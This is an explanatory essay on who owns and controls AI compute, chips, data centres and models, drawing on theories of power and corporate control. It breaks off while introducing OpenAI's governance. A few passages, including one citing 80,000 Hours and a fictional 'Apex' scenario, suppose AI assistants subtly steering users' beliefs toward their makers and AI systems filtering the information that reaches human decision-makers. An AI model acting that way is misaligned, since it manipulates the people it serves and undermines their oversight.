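# Who holds AI power: compute ownership, control of production and the concentration of power

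## Chips, data centres and models, and who owns them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips in large data centres. A few companies make the chips, own the data centres and develop the models. If AI brings great economic and political power, does that power go to the owners of this equipment, to the people who direct the work, or to the governments that can overrule both? Answering this first requires an inventory of what exists and who owns it, because the market shares people cite in this debate measure different things, from sales revenue to electricity.

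### Compute, training and weights

A modern AI model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. When someone asks the model a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in billions of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. In training, the computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text or images, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer has a file of weights that produces useful answers.

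Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without training it again. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models private.

Training and running a model both take compute, the computing capacity of chips. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost around $50 million, and that developing the model probably cost more than $100 million in total, since developers also need compute for trial and error. A single answer costs very little by comparison, but hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than training, so a developer with a popular product needs many chips long after training ends.

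The chips come in many types, so a simple count would mislead. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the field, converts them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that was the most common of its kind in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of low-precision (8-bit) operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can fall short of those.

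### Making the chips

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines use light to print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them.

The machines go to chip manufacturers, above all to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to TSMC, which fabricates nearly the entire world supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give TSMC around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors of every kind. A preprint by Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives Taiwan as a whole 92% of leading-edge fabrication, a figure from a 2021 report. It also puts TSMC's 2025 share of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into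 a single unit, at 90%.

AI chip designers also have more room to expand in fabrication than in packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four big American designers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, computers and other equipment, so a designer that wanted more could outbid a phone maker. In packaging, the same four companies took nearly everything TSMC could produce in late 2024, which left little capacity to win from other buyers.

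By 2025 the tightest supply was in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The largest held about 57% of the market in 2025, according to Akimitsu. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

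Nvidia dominates chip design, though its share depends on how it is measured. Stead and Hobbs give it 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s revenue from data centers and AI has grown 1,300-fold* gives a similar figure, around 85%. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share at just over 66% of computing power in use at the end of 2025, and at about half of the number of chips.

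Prices probably explain much of the gap. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to 26 April 2026, of which about 75% remained after production costs (its gross margin). Google has built its own chips, called TPUs, mainly for its own data centres, and pays its suppliers for them without charging itself a profit. Nvidia's share therefore tends to be higher when measured in dollars than in computing power. The dollar share is the better guide to who earns the money, and the computing share to whose chips provide the computing power.

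Amazon also designs chips while remaining a large customer of Nvidia. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in July 2026 that the chip business would bring in more than $25 billion a year if it stood alone, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's data-centre unit took in $75.2 billion in one quarter in the spring of 2026, or about $25 billion a month.

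### Data centres and electricity

Most finished chips end up with the hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out much of their capacity, while Meta has no cloud business and uses its own internally. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

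These estimates cover chips delivered, including some that had not yet been installed. Epoch assigns the chips to owners by starting from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then using analysts' estimates to help divide that half. It leaves a sizeable minority of chips in a category called "Other".

Stead and Hobbs also write that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of global AI compute. This looks like a slip, because Epoch AI has published a figure of about two-thirds for five companies, including Meta and Oracle. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world total, so subtracting its share from the 71% leaves about 60% for the other four, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google must hold less than that without Oracle. The three largest cloud companies do hold 63% of the cloud infrastructure market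 in Akimitsu's table, but this is a share of revenue and covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

The main source for the longer history is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems from January 2019 to early 2025. The researchers ran automated web searches over successive twelve-day windows and used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results. They checked every candidate by hand and added entries from existing lists. A system qualified if it stood on one campus, used AI chips and reached at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. The paper classes ownership as private if the owner is a company, public if it is a government body or university, and mixed if ownership is joint or a private project got more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

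By this count, companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at a US government laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 chips at an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The most expensive government machines cost about $600 million each.

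The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is very uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private, and the true private share in 2025 may well be above 80%. How much the private share has changed since 2019 is less certain, because the searches presumably missed private systems that year too.

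By country, Pilz and colleagues place about 75% of the performance in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. China's share appeared to reach 40% at the start of 2022, but the authors are unsure whether this was real or a product of thin data. Their 15% does not contradict the 5% in Epoch's later estimate. They recorded where known machines stand, whereas Epoch worked from chip sales and asked which companies own the chips. (Location also bears on whose law applies, which is a matter for later.)

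Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year and now takes up most of their operating profits. They have announced similar growth for 2026. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Most of that is rent, so unlike the hyperscalers' capital spending, it won't leave OpenAI owning many more buildings or chips.

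No company holds a meaningful share of the electricity stage, where the scarce resource is a connection to the grid. One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips draw. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity in the tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to peak demand in the state of New York. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for permission to connect, up from less than two in 2008.

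### Models and products

Frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest current capability, often rent their computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The table lists those estimates alongside the main owners of the hardware.

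| Developer | Compute in use, millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, in part with outside investors |

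CoreWeave is a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips. OpenAI may have had access to more compute than any other developer, but it owned very little of it. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that Google DeepMind could have had more. OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones because the company has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In 2025 it used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for serving users.

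Epoch AI estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. Much of the rest runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or serves smaller developers and other cloud customers.

Data on shares of the model market are scarce. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models, and finds that the largest provider had only 19% of usage in July 2026. He compares the stages of the supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Model usage scores about 1,150, cloud services 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Earlier in the supply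 chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips.

The rise in concentration towards the early stages is convincing because it rests on steps that only one or three companies can perform. The low score for models is weaker evidence, because OpenRouter's customers are people who switch between models, and its data leave out use of the ChatGPT app. Use of consumer products is lopsided. According to the trade site New Space Economy, OpenAI disclosed more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Reuters reported a billion monthly users of the app in June.

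### One request and its owners

Suppose a solicitor types a question into Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and Anthropic's software sends it to Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. This could happen because Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

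The question starts on a laptop that belongs to the solicitor or her firm. It goes to an application owned by Anthropic, then over the networks of several telecommunications companies to a building in Memphis. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, controls the building, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors part-own some of xAI's data centres. Other companies may own the power lines that supply the building.

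Inside the data centre, the question reaches a group of Nvidia chips, probably H100s or H200s, owned by SpaceX or its partners. Nvidia still owns the design but not the chips it sold, and neither TSMC nor the memory maker has any remaining claim on the parts they made. The chips' memory holds a copy of Claude's weights, which belongs to Anthropic. The chips use these weights, and electricity that SpaceX pays for, to compute the answer, which returns by the same route as the question.

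If the software had sent the same question to Project Rainier in Indiana, Amazon's Trainium2 chips would have processed it on Amazon's campus, and Nvidia would have had no part in it. The solicitor would see no difference. Epoch counts the Memphis chips under SpaceX in its table of owners and under Anthropic in its table of users.

### Who decides

Neither entry records who decides what the chips do. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, and warns that a data centre listed under one company may have several owners or serve as security for a loan. Rented chips are listed under the cloud company, even when only the developer renting them chooses what runs on them. The category "China" covers chips that Chinese companies bought, which the Chinese government does not necessarily own.

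The same ownership figures can also cover different arrangements. OpenAI runs its own models in the data centres it rents from Microsoft. When Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, OpenAI takes part of the revenue but, according to Epoch AI, has no operational control over the machines. The figures count the chips in both cases as Microsoft's. At Google, about half of the compute for machine learning goes to the cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with the rest of the company. Google's quarter of the world total doesn't show who inside the company decides this split, or how quickly they could change it.

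SpaceX chose the tenant for the Memphis chips, and the tenant chooses which model to run on them. Whether SpaceX could end the lease early, on what grounds and with how many weeks' notice, depends on the contract terms, which chip counts don't include.

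## What power means and when it is concentrated

A company with a million AI chips has the power to train models that few others could train. This does not automatically give it power over other people, which concerns what they do or have to put up with. In an encyclopedia entry, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) defines power in general as the capacity to bring about significant effects, and speaks of power over people when those effects damage their interests. A hospital that uses AI to read scans gains power to diagnose disease. It also gains power over its radiologists if it can now cut their pay because it needs them less.

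Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They take the part about resistance from the sociologist Max Weber. Much of the debate among political scientists since Weber has been about resistance that an observer cannot see.

### Power over people

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn off the main road has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep to the right anyway.

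Dahl measured A's power over B as the probability that B does something when A tries to bring it about, minus the probability that B does it when A does not try. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading is therefore 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl separates this amount of power from its base, meaning the resources that A can draw on, and from its means, such as a threat or a promise, by which A uses those otherwise inert resources.

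Suppose a cloud company threatens to end an AI developer's lease unless the developer withdraws a competing product. If the threat raises the chance of withdrawal from 5% to 80%, the cloud company's power in this matter is 0.75. If a rival has the same capacity available at the same price, the threat might leave the chance at 5%, in which case the cloud company's power would be zero even though it owns the same chips.

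A researcher who studies only decisions will miss the issues that never come up for decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines "nondecision-making" as the practice of limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. International meetings on AI may offer an example. According to *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), the summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 and the related G7 and United Nations processes concentrated on safety risks and common regulatory standards, and barely addressed who can produce AI at all. This would be nondecision-making if, for example, a government rich in compute had refused to attend unless the subject was left out. Ereli offers no evidence of that, and the organisers may have thought safety was more urgent.

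Bachrach and Baratz also object to treating power as a possession. They imagine an armed sentry who orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one too, so the gun gave the sentry no power over him. If the stranger charges the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force without getting him to comply. In their strict sense, A has power over B only when B gives way for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. They add that A may always get his way just because he never asks for anything B would refuse. A cloud company whose customers accept all its terms could be in this position.

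People may raise no objection because someone has influenced what they believe and want. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, first published in 1974, calls this the third dimension of power, after winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda. An AI assistant with hundreds of millions of users could influence its users in this way. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that assistants may come to give advice that subtly favours the companies that built them, either because the companies trained them to or because nobody checked. If users then came to oppose regulation of those companies, there would be no conflict to observe and no demand to keep off an agenda.

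This is hard to tell apart from genuine agreement. The anthropologist James Scott argued that dominated people usually only pretend to consent, and resist behind the scenes. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that people often scale down their wishes to what seems possible without anyone making them do so. Researchers could settle part of the question for AI assistants by randomly assigning people to different assistants and comparing their opinions some months later. This would apply Dahl's subtraction to beliefs. It could show that the assistants influenced users' opinions, but not that the new opinions went against the users' interests, which is the part of Lukes's theory that his critics most dispute.

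Lukes later corrected his original definition, under which A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests. He now holds that power is a capacity, which someone may have without ever using it, or may use for other people's benefit. Baldwin defends Dahl, arguing that the critics attacked one of the measures in Dahl's later study of New Haven, a count of successful proposals and vetoes, rather than his 1957 concept. This seems right, because Dahl's subtraction doesn't refer to votes or open conflict. Researchers can therefore apply it to agendas and beliefs as well, if they can estimate what would have happened otherwise.

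### Is compute a fifth structure of power?

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called the kind of power Dahl described relational. She contrasted it with structural power, which she described as "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). A government that tells a chip company to cancel one sale uses relational power. If it writes the licensing rules that every chip company and foreign customer must plan around, it has structural power, even in a year when it refuses no licences.

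Strange named four sources of structural power. Security is the ability to protect or threaten others, and production is control over what gets made and how. Finance is control over credit. Knowledge covers beliefs, ideas and technical expertise, including who counts as an expert.

Ereli argues that compute has become a fifth structure or, more precisely, the material base on which the other four increasingly depend. Armed forces plan with AI-enabled intelligence, companies run supply chains with algorithms, banks use AI to score credit, and large models filter and generate much of what people read. A few firms supply this compute, and Ereli cites the large market shares of Nvidia and the three biggest cloud companies as evidence.

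These are two separate claims, and the stronger one, that compute lies beneath the other four structures, fails. It would require those structures to depend on compute more than compute depends on them. But compute depends on the production structure for chips, through TSMC and ASML, and on profits and credit to pay for data centres. Governments also decide who may buy the chips. By Ereli's own account, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Ereli's market shares measure how few firms supply compute, not how far finance or security depends on it. To show how far finance does, for instance, one would need to know how much of a country's banking would stop if its AI data centres shut down for a week, since most payments ran on ordinary computers long before chatbots existed.

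The weaker claim, that compute is a fifth structure alongside the four, is partly a matter of classification. In *States and Markets* (1988), Strange treated transport, trade, energy and welfare as secondary structures. She classed energy as secondary even though armies, factories, banks and universities all need it, and by that standard compute would be secondary too. In *An Eclectic Approach* (1991), she added technology to her scheme, but as a factor that, like states and markets, changes the four structures. However, Pustovitovskij and Kremer (2012) complain that scholars have assumed a fixed number of structures without demonstrating it, so Strange's choice of four is not in itself a reason to reject a fifth.

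It seems simplest to treat compute as part of the production structure, and to ask in each case whose choices its owner can limit. One reason to insist on an owner comes from Guzzini (1993), who would keep the word "power" for what agents do and use "governance" for effects that no particular agent causes. Ereli counts shortages of electricity and water among the mechanisms of "compute coercion", although he says they operate without anyone needing to make a decision. A country without spare electricity for data centres is at a disadvantage, but nobody has necessarily exercised power over it.

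### Four sources that do not reduce to one

According to Burns's survey of theories of power, the sociologist Michael Mann divided power by source into four types in 1986: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and shared norms, and economic power from producing and distributing what they need to live. Military power is organised violence. Political power, for Mann, belongs to the state and comes from the central regulation of a territory.

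Mann held that none of the four sources of power reduces to another because each works through its own organisations, which recruit different people and reach different distances. Early Christianity spread through the Roman Empire without an army or control of the state. Many medieval kings could tax and judge their subjects but had to ask nobles for soldiers. For this reason Mann separated military from political power, which Weber had joined. He also rejected the Marxist view that economic power is ultimately decisive. The sources constantly affect one another, and the holder of one can often use it to gain some of another, though the attempt can fail.

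If Mann is right, owning compute brings economic power but not necessarily political power. For example, Nvidia had the chips and Chinese customers had the money, but the American government could still stop the sales with export controls. Nvidia then made modified, slightly slower chips that the first rules allowed, and the government restricted those too.

Advanced AI could weaken Mann's argument, which depends on a church, a company, an army and a ministry each needing different people. 80,000 Hours thinks large AI workforces might one day do the work of soldiers, officials and persuaders. Whoever controlled enough compute could then staff all four kinds of organisation with AI. They would still need access to the army and the ministries, which belong to states.

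### Counting who can act and who can block

Power becomes more concentrated when important decisions need the cooperation or consent of fewer people. Two counts measure this. The first is the size of the smallest group that can carry out a decision even if everyone else refuses to help. The second is the size of the smallest group that can block a decision even if everyone else wants it. On a board of n members where a proposal needs q votes, the counts are q and n − q + 1. For a board of nine, the counts are as follows.

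| Rule | Smallest group that can carry a decision | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The chair decides alone | 1 | 1 |
| Simple majority (5 votes) | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds (6 votes) | 6 | 4 |
| Unanimity (9 votes) | 9 | 1 |

One person can block a decision both when the rule is unanimity and when the chair decides alone. Under unanimity, every member can block a decision, but none can act alone. When the chair decides alone, the others can neither act without the chair nor stop the chair from acting. Power is most concentrated when the same small group can both act without others' consent and block others from acting.

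The count should include the people who carry out a decision as well as those who vote on it. Suppose the board decides by simple majority and then needs any 20 of the company's 100 engineers to do the work. The smallest group that can act is 25 people, made up of five directors and 20 engineers. The smallest group that can block the decision is five directors, though 81 engineers could also block it. If AI takes over the engineers' work, they lose their veto. The smallest group that can act falls from 25 to five, while the smallest group that can block stays at five. In this case, the size of the smallest group that can act is therefore the better warning sign that power is becoming concentrated.

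Formal rules can also mislead about who holds power. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional future in which a company called Apex holds three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development. Under a simple majority, three members can neither pass nor block a proposal on their own. But Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers and security systems, which draft most proposals and control what information reaches the other members, and the council ends up doing what Apex wants. Counting votes would miss this influence, but it would show up if we asked Dahl's question of what the other six members would have done without Apex's systems.

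Power can be concentrated even when market share is spread evenly. A market of ten cloud companies with 10% each scores 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, too low to count as highly concentrated. But if one minister can order all ten to cut off a customer, one person can still deny that customer cloud service.

Unequal wealth is also different from concentrated power. The three richest men in the world are worth around $1 trillion, according to 80,000 Hours, while over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Walmart, the largest, has revenue equal to about 0.6%, and even that overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from others. Fortunes can grow without changing who has to consent to a law, and a parliament that gives up its veto to a president concentrates power without making anyone richer.

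### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The disempowerment may be political, economic or military, or it may consist of control over what people know and believe.

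80,000 Hours describes the outcome as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. No institution makes all such decisions today, not even the most powerful government, so a group that seized one government would not yet fit this description. The article treats permanence as a likely consequence and a reason for worry, while Stead and Hobbs make it part of the definition.

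A case can therefore meet one definition and not the other. If a council of ten people made every major decision in the world for five years and then, as promised, handed power back, it would meet the 80,000 Hours description during those years. Stead and Hobbs would not count it, provided that others really could have removed it. If AI companies permanently took over most of the income that used to go to workers, while many governments, courts and rival firms went on deciding other questions, Stead and Hobbs could count this as economic disempowerment of the majority. It would fall short of the 80,000 Hours standard because decisions would remain spread among many people.

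Stead and Hobbs are less clear on whether an actor must use its power. Their definition speaks of acquiring "sufficient power" to disempower people, and their explanation then adds that the actor needs to use it. Lukes's correction suggests that the capacity should be enough. People who keep their rights only because a small group has so far chosen not to remove them have already lost the ability to stop it. (The two definitions also have a common background, since Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, commented on drafts of the other.)

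### Four cases

Suppose one company owns every AI data centre in a country whose courts can enforce their orders. Three of its five directors can raise prices, but they cannot keep them up after a judge forbids it, because officials can seize the company's money. The directors therefore hold concentrated power over prices but not over the law. This limit lasts only while the courts can enforce their orders. If the courts and the police came to rely on the company's data centres for their daily work, the company might be able to ignore the judge.

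An absolute ruler of a poor country may own no AI chips and still decide alone on taxes, arrests and war. In practice, such decisions usually depend on more than one person. As Stead and Hobbs note, heads of state have needed military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. If a ruler needs a dozen such people, loyal AI systems could replace them all. Power inside the country would then be about as concentrated as it can be, but it would not be extreme in either of the senses above, because most of the world's people live elsewhere.

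If the staff of a large group of data centres refuse to run them, the owner has what Dahl calls a base and, for the moment, little else. He can block other people's plans by locking the doors or selling the buildings, but he cannot train a model. If training needs 20 of his 100 engineers, 81 of them can stop it by refusing to work, until he finds replacements. The engineers cannot lawfully run the machines without him either, though legal title is not the same as actual control.

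Finally, suppose one engineer alone holds the access keys to a company's AI systems. She can block anything that requires them. Some keys would also let her copy the weights or change the model overnight by herself, while others would only let her keep colleagues out. Her employer can threaten to dismiss or sue her, and if it can reset the keys within a day, her power lasts no longer than that. If the company gave a second person a full set of keys, either of them could act alone, but it would take both of them to block something. If it instead required both sets for every change, they would have to act together, and either could block a change by refusing.

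## Owning an AI system and controlling it

At the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, SpaceX and its tenant Anthropic each have some of the rights an owner usually has. SpaceX receives the rent and can sell its share of the building. Anthropic uses the chips, earns money from them, and can keep other developers off them while the lease lasts.

Lawyers describe ownership as a bundle of rights because different people can hold different rights to the same asset. Five of these rights matter most for AI: the rights to receive income from an asset, use it, exclude others from it, sell it, and decide anything about it that no contract or law has settled. A company can also divide rights among its shareholders by issuing some shares that carry only a claim on profits and others that carry only votes.

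### Shareholders who own and managers who control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American corporations outside finance. They held that control belongs to whoever can, in practice, choose a majority of the board. In 44% of the companies, which had 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough stock to do this. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, had about a third of 1% of the stock. Thousands of small shareholders signed over their votes to a committee the managers had picked, so the managers in effect chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

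In another 21% of the companies, someone with a small investment controlled the board through what Berle and Means called a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies or a class of shares with extra votes. In 1925, for example, the bankers Dillon, Read controlled the car maker Dodge Brothers, worth about $130 million, with voting shares that had cost them less than $2.25 million. Other investors held non-voting shares.

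Henry Manne argued in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965) that the threat of a takeover limits managers' freedom. If they run a company badly, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy a majority of the shares cheaply and replace them. This depends on the shares on sale carrying enough votes to control the company, so it doesn't apply when a founder holds a majority of the votes through a separate class of shares. No outsider can then buy control without the founder's agreement.

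### Decisions that no contract covers

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that it matters who owns an asset because contracts about its use have gaps. A five-year lease on a data centre can fix the rent, the number of chips and the permitted hours of downtime, but it probably won't cover what happens if a much better chip appears in the third year and needs the same power supply. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide in such cases a residual right of control, and they define the owner as the party that has it.

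These rights affect behaviour long before a gap appears. If a firm expects its partner to demand a share of the gains later, it will spend less on creating them.

Suppose an AI lab and a cloud provider can together earn 100 from a cluster of chips. The lab could spend 20 on adapting its software to the cluster, which would raise the joint value to 130. Since the spending creates 30, both firms together would be better off. They bargain over the proceeds afterwards, and each gets its outside option, meaning what it could earn without the other, plus half of whatever remains. If V is the joint value, a the lab's outside option and b the provider's, then:

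lab's share = a + ½(V − a − b)

If the lab rents the cluster, each side has an outside option of 40, and the new software would be useless on any other cluster. If the lab owns the cluster, it can keep using both without the provider, so its outside option is 60 without the investment and 90 with it. The provider's outside option is then only 10.

| | Lab's share without investing | Lab's share after investing | Gain, before the cost of 20 |
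|---|---|---|---|
| Lab rents the cluster | 40 + ½(100 − 80) = 50 | 40 + ½(130 − 80) = 65 | 15 |
| Lab owns the cluster | 60 + ½(100 − 70) = 75 | 90 + ½(130 − 100) = 105 | 30 |

The lab therefore invests only if it owns the cluster. The provider could solve the problem by paying half the cost, since the lab would then spend 10 to gain 15. But the provider would need to know how much effort the lab's engineers had put in, and a court would struggle to check this.

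Ownership by the lab can also discourage the provider from investing. Suppose the provider could spend 20 on better cooling, which would again raise the joint value by 30. If the provider owns the cluster and can offer the improvement to other tenants, its outside option rises from 40 to 70 and its share from 50 to 80, so it invests. If the lab owns the cluster, the cooling improves the lab's outside option instead. The provider gets 25 with or without the investment, so it has no reason to invest. Grossman and Hart conclude that when no contract can secure the investment that matters more, the side making that investment should be the owner.

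The lab may have enough reason to invest without owning anything. Its gain from investing equals half of the 30 in extra joint value plus half of any rise in its own outside option, as long as the provider's outside option stays the same. It will therefore invest if being able to use the software on another company's chips would raise its outside option by more than 10. A lab that writes software for several types of chip can get part of the benefit of ownership while still renting.

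The result also depends on how the two sides bargain. In *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?* (1998), David de Meza and Ben Lockwood considered negotiations in which a threat to leave counts only if the party would do better elsewhere. The two sides then split the joint value equally unless one of them could get more by leaving. With the numbers above, a lab that owned the cluster would get 60 without investing and 90 after investing, so it would still invest. But if owning the cluster gave it an outside option of only 30, rising to 60 after investing, its share would go from 50 to 65, as if it were renting, and it would not invest. Under the original bargaining rule, the same outside options would have given it 60 and then 90, and it would have invested.

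### Access to what the firm needs

In Grossman and Hart's theory, people who own no assets have little power. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that such people can gain power through access to a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or another person. Access means being able to use the resource or work with it. An engineer who spends three years on a company's training cluster learns how to keep large training runs from failing. The company can't own that skill, and she can take it elsewhere.

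Access to an asset gives a worker power only if she makes herself valuable, so it may encourage her to specialise more than ownership would. An owner who adapts an asset to one partner often makes it worth less to everyone else, which weakens his position if the partnership ends. A worker who only has access doesn't have this concern. But the firm's owner still decides who gets access, and he can train ten engineers to do the same job so that none of them gains much power by threatening to leave.

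Rajan and Zingales attribute power both to the people who grant access to a resource and to the people who have used that access to become hard to replace. A cloud company grants access when it rents out chips, and a model developer does so when it lets another firm build on its weights.

### Directing production with assets that others own

A company can also direct work that other companies carry out with their own staff and equipment. Cecilia Rikap, in Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, published by the British think tank in 2024, compares this to franchising. The owner of a hotel brand sets the rules, prices and designs that each franchised hotel must follow and takes a share of its revenue, without owning the hotel. Rikap argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google govern much of the AI industry in a similar way, by controlling the knowledge and computing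 that other firms need. (She treats this as part of a wider theory of intellectual monopoly.)

Her most direct evidence concerns Amazon's online marketplace for cloud software, which had 6,783 registered partners in January 2023. The partners owned the programs they sold, but Amazon required them to submit price changes for approval, which took one to three months, and capped their annual price increases. Amazon also offered standard licensing contracts for sales to customers. Owners normally have the right to set the price of their own products, but Amazon had taken over much of that right within its marketplace.

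Rikap also finds that companies can give software away and keep some control over it. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and outside developers improved software around them at no cost to Meta. The licence let most companies use the models but required any with more than 700 million active users to ask for separate permission, so Meta kept the right to exclude its largest rivals.

Rikap's evidence on investment is weaker. She reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. She also took every AI company in the Crunchbase database that had received funding since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and mapped which of the 150 most connected investors had backed the same companies. At least one technology giant appeared in every cluster of investors except those specialising in healthcare. She concludes that these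 giants are "controlling most of the AI start-ups' universe".

The map cannot support this conclusion because it counts investments without their amounts, and a company can be among a start-up's five main investors without a board seat or even a vote. Showing control would require cases in which a start-up changed its plans because of what an investor wanted, and Rikap offers few of these. In one, she says, Microsoft pressed OpenAI to pause work on more advanced models and turn its existing model into a product, which became ChatGPT.

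Rikap also infers too much from the number of sellers on Amazon's marketplace. Of the registered partners, 2,374 offered only one service, and she treats the sellers' turnover as completely dependent on the big technology companies. But a firm that lists one service there may earn most of its money from customers who buy from it directly. Her argument is much stronger when she cites a rule that Amazon or Meta imposed than when she has only a list of investors or sellers.

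### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the year Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. The non-profit's board kept the right to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. This board controlled the company by Berle and Means's test, though its members had not supplied the money.

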